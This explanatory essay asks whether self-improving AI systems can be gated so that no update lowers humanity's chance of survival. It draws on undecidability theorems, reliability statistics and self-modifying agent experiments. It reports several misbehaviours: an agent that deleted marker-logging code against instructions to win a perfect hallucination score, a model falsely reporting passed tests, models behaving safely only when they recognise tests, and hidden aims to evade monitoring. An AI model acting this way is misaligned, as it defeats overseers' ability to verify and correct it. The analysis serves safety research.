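Longer rulebooks can cover more safe programs but never all of them. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out at least one safe program of about n bits.

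### Older arguments for the same conclusion

These results are closely related to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates this theorem. Their additions include the explicit candidate that exploits the gate and the result about search.

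*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already applied Rice's theorem to systems that search for better versions of their own code. It also noted that the theorem doesn't stop people from checking programs they designed for a specific purpose, although they may struggle to decide what counts as an improvement.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about harm to people. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then runs a procedure that harms people. The second program does harm only if the first halts. So anyone who could always tell whether a program is harmful could also tell whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

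Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm can reliably contain such a system, and that the best anyone can hope for is a small error rate. That rate must be an average over some collection of programs, because Moser and colleagues' result on randomness rules out a small chance of error on every program.

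*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the argument to present-day agents, which combine a language model with a computer that runs code. The model always finishes each step, but the code it asks the computer to run may never finish. An agent could run one program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program will finish. Franco and Gershenson also find that agents that are safe on their own can become unsafe in a group. A gate that approves each new component separately could therefore approve a dangerous combination.

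*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) relies mainly on a different argument. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it. Somebody must then check the checker, and so on without end. Extra checks raise our confidence but never make it complete, and the last checker is usually a person whose reasoning nobody can fully verify. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe.

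This argument applies equally to bridges, medicines and arithmetic, so it doesn't show that AI is especially hard to check. Doubt about the checker matters to the no-decrease promise in the same way as doubt about the axioms, but a one-in-a-trillion doubt would be a poor practical reason to reject an update. Yampolskiy also suggests, but doesn't prove, that more capable systems are harder to control and verify, which would be a more specific reason to worry about AI.

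### How often would the bad cases come up?

The theorems concern the worst case. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares them with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. People can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, engineers predict the behaviour of particular programs every day, and researchers have formally verified an operating system.

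Alfonseca and colleagues argued that checkable programs would be too restricted to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that a very capable system doesn't need to run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could prevent it from doing so. This seems right in principle, but developers may not build systems this way, and many current agents already write and run their own code.

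Some evidence also suggests that the difficult cases are rare. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. But a self-improving system doesn't propose updates at random. If it learns from the gate's verdicts, it may get better at finding updates that the gate wrongly accepts, even if no one intended this. The simulations are weak evidence of how often that would happen.

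Another reply is that the no-decrease promise requires only a sound gate, which can still admit some updates. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every program it must refuse. It can admit or refuse the rest, so it needn't classify every program correctly. The theorems therefore leave the promise possible, but a developer who keeps it must give up some good updates. How much this matters in practice depends on which updates are lost. Losing a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture would matter little, but it would be a serious loss to reject a much safer successor because it was hard to verify.

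### Checking for a limited time

A proof about programs that may run forever might seem irrelevant, because the promise has an end date and real computers have limited memory. Schmidhuber responded similarly to Rice's theorem in *Gödel Machines*, arguing that infinite domains don't matter to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events.

Moser and colleagues show that time limits remove the original problem. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the gate considers a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps and choose one that scores higher than the current version. The trick candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

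Other researchers rely on the same restriction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a time limit to make its measure of improvement computable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system accepts correction from people. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, but the paper shows that checking for violations over a fixed number of steps can be efficient.

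The difficulty in checking for human survival is the number of steps involved. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct must spend nearly the entire time limit on some programs. In the worst case, checking what a system would do over ten years could therefore take about ten years on the same hardware. Franco and Gershenson find that predicting an agent's safety under finite limits is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for solving them can take exponential time.

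Moser and colleagues extend their method to a system that interacts with its environment, provided the environment has a finite, computable description. This makes the calculation much larger, because the gate works through every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, the hundred steps an agent might take in an afternoon produce 10^100 sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

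*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system but undecidable across all possible finite hardware configurations. So even if all hardware is finite, a developer can't check a self-improving system once for every machine it might move to, and each move needs a new check.

### How the true score can fall at every step

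A time limit also allows failure without a trick candidate. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raises the measured score every time while lowering the true score.

In one example, a program has six tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right before a time limit. The original program solves all six, but none within the limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task in time but fail at another.

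| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate is sound and complete for the measured score, so it accepts all three updates. Together, they raise the measured score from 0 to 3 and lower the true score from 6 to 3. No program in the series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

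A longer time limit would reveal the loss at the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They do not establish how far the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule. The example is artificial, but an update could lower the chance of survival in the same way if its benefits appeared during testing and its dangers years later.

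### Building systems that are easier to check

Developers could also restrict what they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting with components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the safety property. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody has to solve the general problem.

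The proposal depends on knowing which combinations preserve the property. Franco and Gershenson's result about groups of agents shows that we can't take this for granted. The rule is easy to find for a property such as always giving a number between 0 and 1, but harder to find for human survival, because a component's effect depends on what people and other systems do with it.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt. Ordinary neural networks already halt on every input because they perform a fixed number of operations. In principle, someone could check every possible input, but an input of only 100 bytes has 2^800 possible values. Another method requires less computation: run a judge program on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. The resulting system never gives an output that the judge would reject.

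Running the model in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that it halts. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring it with a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned. The filter's guarantee also depends on how good the judge is. A judge that looks at one output at a time could approve a thousand harmless-looking messages that together help someone start a war.

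### Gates that consult people

Moser and colleagues' theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, not to gates that refer decisions to people. The researchers see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automatic loop.

People could still misjudge updates. Serving on a review committee wouldn't enable them to settle Goldbach's conjecture, for example. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's observation that a person who follows strict rules with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. If reviewers followed a fixed checklist and always reached a verdict, the theorem would apply to them too. A system could also learn to predict its reviewers, as it could learn to predict a program.

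Human reviewers are most useful when they can do more than approve or reject an update. They can ask for a simpler design, order a new experiment or refuse to decide until they understand the change. This may slow development a great deal, and reviewers may still make mistakes, but they can change the question when the original is too hard to answer.

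## Testing whether a new version is no worse than the old one

Reviewers who can order new experiments still need to know what those experiments could show. Even a perfect test result shows little about the risk of a rare disaster.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take as the upper limit for p the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for small p,

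p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a developer needs about three million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

Even then, the developer has put a limit on the new version's failure rate without comparing it to the old one's. Suppose the old version fails once in a billion trials and the new one once in ten million. The new version fails a hundred times as often, but it has a 74% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. The old version would almost certainly do the same, and the two records would look identical.

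The trials must also be independent, which three million variations on one question would not be. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can drop this assumption by accounting for doubts about it in the calculation.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on it began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Such a strict limit makes sense because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

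In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because each remaining bug appears less often than the last. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

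Testing can become feasible if a system receives inputs only rarely, because testers can then run through years of operation in a short time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the required testing time falls to 16 days. They consider this optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also judge whether each answer is right. For AI, the equivalent would be a dangerous decision that seldom comes up and that a developer could simulate quickly, though judging the simulated outcome would be the hard part.

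*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is 50%. To justify a higher figure, the observer must start with a strong, well-supported belief that the program is reliable.

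A developer might hope to get those beliefs from its record with earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Starting from ignorance, and assuming that the chance of success is the same each time, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 harmless updates, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next one will be harmless. The chance that the next 20 will all be harmless is only 21/41, or about 51%. Both figures assume that the chance of harm stays the same from one update to the next, which is optimistic when each update produces a more capable system.

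Engineers also traditionally gain confidence by changing one weak part at a time, showing that the new part is better, and leaving the machine in service until it has a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini think this is good practice but works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. In some large programs, reliability levels off after a long history of fixes, and the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. There is also no limit to the damage a bad fix could do. Changing one part at a time is poorly suited to large neural networks because nobody can retrain one ability and be sure the others won't change.

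### When the old version has a good record

Most updates replace a system people already know. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how much the old system's record can support claims about a replacement that people believe to be better. They measured the probability that a system fails when it is needed, such as an emergency shutdown system failing when a reactor overheats.

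Their method asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, then finds the worst case consistent with them. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Nothing in those beliefs limits how bad the new system might be in the other 10% of cases, so the worst case is that it always fails. The expected failure probability is then

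0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

which is about a hundred times the old system's. Being 90% sure that an update is no worse is therefore compatible with expecting a far worse result, and a developer who wants to keep the no-decrease promise has to say how bad the other 10% could be.

Testing helps most at first. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Ten clean trials of the new system lower the worst-case figure to about 0.005, and a thousand lower it to 0.00104. More clean trials barely lower it further, because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that the old system's failure rate is no better than 0.001 and the new system only equals it, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

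To get below this floor, the assessor needs grounds to believe that the old system may be much better than 0.001. For example, if the assessor gives a 50% chance that the old system is perfect, ten thousand clean trials bring the worst-case figure to about 0.00004. Engineers can sometimes defend such a belief about a simple shutdown program, but they would find it very hard to defend about a large language model.

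The saving in test effort can also be small or negative. In one comparison, an assessor who is 90% confident in the improvement needs 100,000 clean trials to support a claim for which the ordinary formula, at 99% confidence, needs about 40,000. An assessor who is 100% confident in the improvement needs 100,000 trials where the formula needs 175,000. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this kind of confidence.

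A follow-up paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), considers a self-driving car whose makers want to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. If they have good reason to be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than required, about 75 million miles are enough.

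Suppose the makers then move the car to a second city, where they believe conditions are no harsher. Up to a point, more clean miles in the first city reduce the number they need in the second. Beyond that point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second, without limit. The makers' stated beliefs allow for the car being very unsafe in the second city if it is very safe in the first, and that possibility carries more weight as the first record grows. The same mathematics applies to a new version of a system. An excellent record for the old version therefore can't support the new one without a reason to think that the two are either both safe or both unsafe.

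Some updates come with a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. If engineers leave a system as it was and add an independent monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, the new arrangement fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too. Salako and colleagues say that this justifies very high confidence, though they note that added safety equipment has occasionally made things worse. There is no comparable argument for a replacement model with new weights.

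### "No worse than before" in railways and medicine

Regulators enforce rules that resemble the promise. French rail engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which official documents now call GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". According to STRMTG, the French government's technical service for guided transport, a 2003 decree required urban systems such as metros and trams to follow the principle. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to demonstrate compliance with the decree that now contains the principle, and its *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) does the same for automated road vehicles.

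"Globally" means that a new tram line may be slightly worse in one respect if it is better in others, as long as overall safety does not fall. The promise that no update lowers the chance of human survival also concerns a net effect. But a railway has accident statistics, a limited list of hazards such as derailment and fire, and older lines to compare with.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets many new medical devices onto the market if the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. For devices with AI software, it also accepts change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what harm might follow. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

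This is probably the closest existing precedent for a check that AI updates must pass. It works best when the device has a narrow job, such as spotting tumours on scans, and doctors can establish the right answers independently. But a developer of general-purpose models can't list in advance what the next version will be able to do.

Even a narrow comparison can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a new plant alarm that goes off falsely less often but misses more real dangers. Whether it makes the plant safer depends on how the operators respond, and the comparison is easy only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one. The same trade-off arises when one AI monitor replaces another.

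### Small losses that add up

Medical researchers have the most developed method for showing that one thing is no worse than another. In a non-inferiority trial, they compare a new treatment with an established one, often because the new one is cheaper or easier to take. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. The new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus established) lies above minus that margin.

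Trials use a margin because without one, a new treatment exactly as good as the old one passes only 2.5% of the time, however large the trial. Suppose both treatments cure 80% of patients. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a trial with about 250 patients in each group has an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 25,000 in each group for the same chance, because a margin one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many patients.

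The no-decrease promise has a margin of zero, so a strict statistical test would reject nearly every update that leaves the chance of survival unchanged, as most harmless updates do. Developers will be tempted to allow a small decrease per update instead, but these allowances add up to a large one over many updates.

Medical statisticians call the result biocreep. Each new treatment becomes the standard for testing the next, so each may be slightly worse than the last. With a margin of 1 percentage point, 20 generations permit a fall of 20 points:

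80% − 20 × 1 point = 60%

and every treatment along the way will have passed its trial.

A fall of the full 20 points is very unlikely in well-run trials, because a treatment that is one point worse passes only 2.5% of the time. But with 25,000 patients in each group, a treatment that is half a point worse passes about 29% of the time. If a developer tries several candidates in each generation and adopts whatever passes, it can regularly adopt treatments that are half a point worse, and 20 such losses lower the cure rate from 80% to 70%.

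The usual remedy is to keep comparing each new treatment with the original one. A developer could likewise test each new version against a fixed early version as well as its predecessor, so that the total loss on that test stays within one margin. This limits creep only in what the test measures. A system's true score can still fall while its measured score rises.

### Nobody can repeat extinction

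The medical example used a cure rate of 80% to match the survival probability of 0.80 in earlier examples. To detect a fall of 1 percentage point in that probability, a developer would need about 25,000 Earths with the old version and 25,000 with the new one. We have only one Earth, and its record is misleading because humans can only ever observe that they have survived so far. A long record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long record for a machine whose observers would survive its failure.

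So the estimate has to come from structured judgement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question into four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

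Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. The assessor estimates the chance that the first fails, then the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have, and multiplies the four numbers. If each is 50%, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in at least some of these stories. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, along with extinction, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

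The conditional part of the calculation is easy to get wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is reckless, and each of the four layers fails with probability 80% if so and 20% otherwise. Each layer still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2, or about 21%. That is more than three times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

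Forecasters who disagree about the starting probabilities can also reach different verdicts on the same update. Suppose an update speeds up AI research but makes dangerous systems easier to detect. One forecaster thinks scientific barriers may well hold, and that the update raises their chance of failing from 50% to 52%. Another thinks they are almost sure to fail anyway, and that the update raises the chance from 99% to 99.5%. Both agree that the update lowers the chance that detection fails from 50% to 49%, and both give each of the two remaining layers a 50% chance of failing.

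| | Chance of destruction without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 6.25% | 6.37% |
| Second forecaster | 12.38% | 12.19% |

The update breaks the promise by the first forecaster's estimate but keeps it by the second's, even though the second forecaster is more pessimistic. They agree about what the update does to oversight but disagree about the future of science, and no test of the new version will settle that soon. The differences are also a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody can claim to estimate such things that precisely.

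### When tests don't resemble use

Ordinary failures are easier to count, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. For example, engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance unit in Ariane 5. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a mistaken belief that the new environment was no more demanding than the old one. The first Ariane 5 was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

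Each more capable version of an AI system is used in a new environment, because people give it harder tasks and more access. Testers can respond by making the tests harsher than real use. Salako and colleagues show that if failure-prone kinds of case are more common in the test than in practice, the failure rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in use. This holds only if the testers know which kinds of case are failure-prone and the system behaves the same way within each kind in the test as in use.

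A model that recognises tests breaks the second condition. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the test cases and behaves safely whenever it does, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Then only n × (1 − r) of the trials are informative, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of tests (r = 90%), three million clean trials support a limit of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, they support no limit. This calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes the model is equally likely to recognise any test. Tests that offer a chance to escape human control matter most here, and they may be the easiest to recognise.

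If an AI can recognise when it is being tested, a new version can look safer than the old one when it is actually worse. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 real cases and recognises 20% of tests, while the new one misbehaves in 3 of every 1,000 and recognises 60%. If both behave well whenever they recognise a test, the old version fails 1.6 tests per 1,000 and the new one fails 1.2. The new version looks 25% safer even though it misbehaves 50% more often in real use. To compare versions using test results, a developer therefore needs to measure how often each one recognises the tests, and repeat this for every update.

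### Evidence that doesn't need a catastrophe

Developers can find evidence that bears on the promise by looking for warning signs, just as an engineer can tell from a crack that a bridge has become more dangerous without seeing it collapse. They can look inside a model, using interpretability methods that try to read what its internal activity represents, or they can count minor events in its behaviour that would come before a disaster.

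Suppose an assessor puts the survival probability at 0.80 with the old version. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version has a hidden aim of evading control. Survival has a probability of 0.60 if it does and 0.82 if it doesn't. The overall figure is

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.798

so adopting the update would break the promise. Now the developer examines the new version's internals with a method that detects such an aim 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 2.3%, and the survival probability rises to about 0.815. The update now keeps the promise, after one examination and no catastrophes.

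With the same rate of false alarms, the method needs to detect only about 15% of hidden aims for a clean result to raise the figure to 0.80. This is the best reply to the argument from the rule of three, since the promise is only about how estimates compare.

The weak point is the estimate of the detection rate. Researchers can train models with hidden aims and count how many the method finds, but aims that arise by accident may look different from planted ones. If the method flags 5% of models with accidental aims and also 5% of models with no hidden aims, a clean result gives no evidence about whether a model has such aims. An update may also change the model's internals enough that a method validated on the old version no longer works on the new one.

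Counting minor events has a similar weakness, because the developer must judge how often they would lead to disaster without any disasters to go by. Suppose the old version tries to evade its monitoring 40 times in a million tasks and the new one 20 times. If one attempt in 10,000 would lead to disaster with either version, the update halves the danger. But if the new version is more capable and three of its attempts in 10,000 would lead to disaster, the update raises the danger by half.

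Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence increases confidence, but by less than people expect. A good development record followed by a long test without failures should make an assessor more confident than either alone, but not dramatically more, because neither is strong evidence about very rare failures. Evidence about a model's internals could add more than another million clean trials, provided it and the tests go wrong for different reasons. A model that has learned to hide its aims from testers might pass both the tests and an inspection of its internals.

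## What has happened to safety across real updates

Researchers have built several systems that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the versions that do well on performance tests. These experiments show what happens to ordinary safeguards, such as refusing to write malicious software, when nobody selects for safety, but they can't measure the chance of human survival. Companies that build the most capable models do test for safety, but their records are harder to interpret.

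### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool might help one coding agent and hinder another. Their system therefore makes the change and then measures the result.

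It starts with a single coding agent built around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), whose weights never change. Each step goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
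4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

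The archive accepts agents that score lower than their parents, and the best agent's line of descent includes two such drops. A gate that refused every drop would have blocked that route. This supports counting later decisions when judging an update, but the drops did little harm here because the agents ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers, and the researchers could abandon a bad one without harm.

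Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. They warn that if the tests don't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify a fault from one generation to the next.

### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how an update can defeat the test used to evaluate it. Claude sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text when its input became very long. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 steps to see whether it could fix this problem.

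To detect the fault, the agent's software logged special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking program counted an invented tool use if those markers appeared in the model's own text. An agent got the top score of 2 if it never invented a tool use and really used tools every time it called the model.

One agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but the model still invented tool results. The agent had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the checking program could not detect the invented results. A gate that selected the highest score would have chosen this agent over the first.

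The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the program. Hiding it reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The agent could still edit the logging code that produced the checking program's evidence. A safer design would record that evidence with software that the agent cannot modify.

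Later systems score much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solved 78.3% of a 60-task selection from SWE-bench. It also cites AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the test, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score suggests that the developer must also protect the data the evaluation uses.

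### Why a good version can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After a search had finished, they compared the score it had used to judge an agent with the best score that any of that agent's descendants had reached.

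On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' best score was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for a similar system called SICA, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents' own scores therefore accounted for only about 8% (0.285 squared) of the variation in their descendants' best scores.

Their alternative is to score an agent by the share of tests that its whole clade passes. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 36 of 60. A is the better programmer, but its clade passes 42% of the tests and B's passes 50%, so the search is more likely to continue from B.

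The clade score had a correlation of 0.778 with the descendants' best results, in a calculation that gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the clade score was clearly ahead with or without the weighting. The new system also found a better final agent in less than half the computing time. That agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

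A good test result for one version may therefore be little evidence that the no-decrease promise will hold for the versions it produces. Wang and colleagues measured coding ability, so it remains open whether safety scores predict the safety of descendants any better. Their remedy of scoring clades would also be awkward to use for safety, because a developer must first build and test some of the descendants.

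A system that knew the true value of each clade (an agent and all its descendants) could provably make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under assumptions that include counting only the final agent's score and being able to repeat every trial under the same conditions. Those assumptions suit coding tests in a sandbox, but they fail for human survival, because no later agent can make up for an earlier catastrophe.

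### Safety lost while agents learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for harm that arises as an agent improves itself, even if nobody attacks it or deliberately trains it on harmful examples. They tested agents that learned by retraining their models, storing memories, making tools or reorganizing their work.

The largest loss of safety came from memory. An agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies from its attempts. Adding these notes to its prompt lowered its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the success rate of those requests from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights never changed, so a gate that examined only new weights would have missed this update.

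Reorganizing the work had a similar effect. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve coding problems and settled on making three separate attempts and choosing among the results. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure did not look dangerous, but the selection step could pick a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

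If each of three independent attempts has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the chance that all three are refusals is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. A selector that picks a refusal only when it has no alternative would therefore produce a refusal rate close to the one Shao and colleagues observed. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so this may be only part of the explanation.

They also tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns from solving them. All of these models became less safe, even though the training data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined through small losses that added up, as in biocreep.

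Memory could also cause a sudden loss of safety. In a customer service simulation, an agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. Catching such a loss requires frequent tests, because a single experience can be enough to cause it.

Simple repairs only partly helped. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules. For the reorganized workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety in the selection step.

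| Update | Refusal rate before | After the update | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each repair recovered about a quarter of the loss. For one retrained model, extra safety training raised the rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the rate before retraining.

In tests, agents that made their own tools often behaved unsafely, but the results can't show whether they had become less safe, because there was no earlier version to compare them with. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused to turn the code into a tool only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety raised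 the refusal rate to 69%.

None of these updates had to pass a safety test before the agent adopted it. A test that measured refusals would have rejected the memory and workflow updates in the table. The experiments are therefore good evidence that updates don't automatically preserve safety, but much weaker evidence that safety must decline even when developers test for it. Soni's agent software, which had to pass safety tests at every release, kept its original rules throughout.

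### Comparing one frontier model with the next

Anthropic rated alignment risk, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5. The second rating is higher, but a rating can change because the model behaves differently, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves, or because the company has better tests or has become more cautious.

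Whether an update broke the no-decrease promise depends partly on which of these causes applies. If the new model behaves just as the old one did but could do more damage, the update may have lowered the chance of survival. If only the tests improved, they may have revealed an existing danger, and the update need not have broken the promise.

A developer can separate the effect of new tests from a change in the model by running the old model on the new tests. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of the old tests and its successor misbehaves in 4% of a new, harder set. If the old model would have misbehaved in 5% of the new set, the successor does better on those tests, even though 4% is higher than the old model's original 2%. Ratings based on different tests for each model leave out this comparison.

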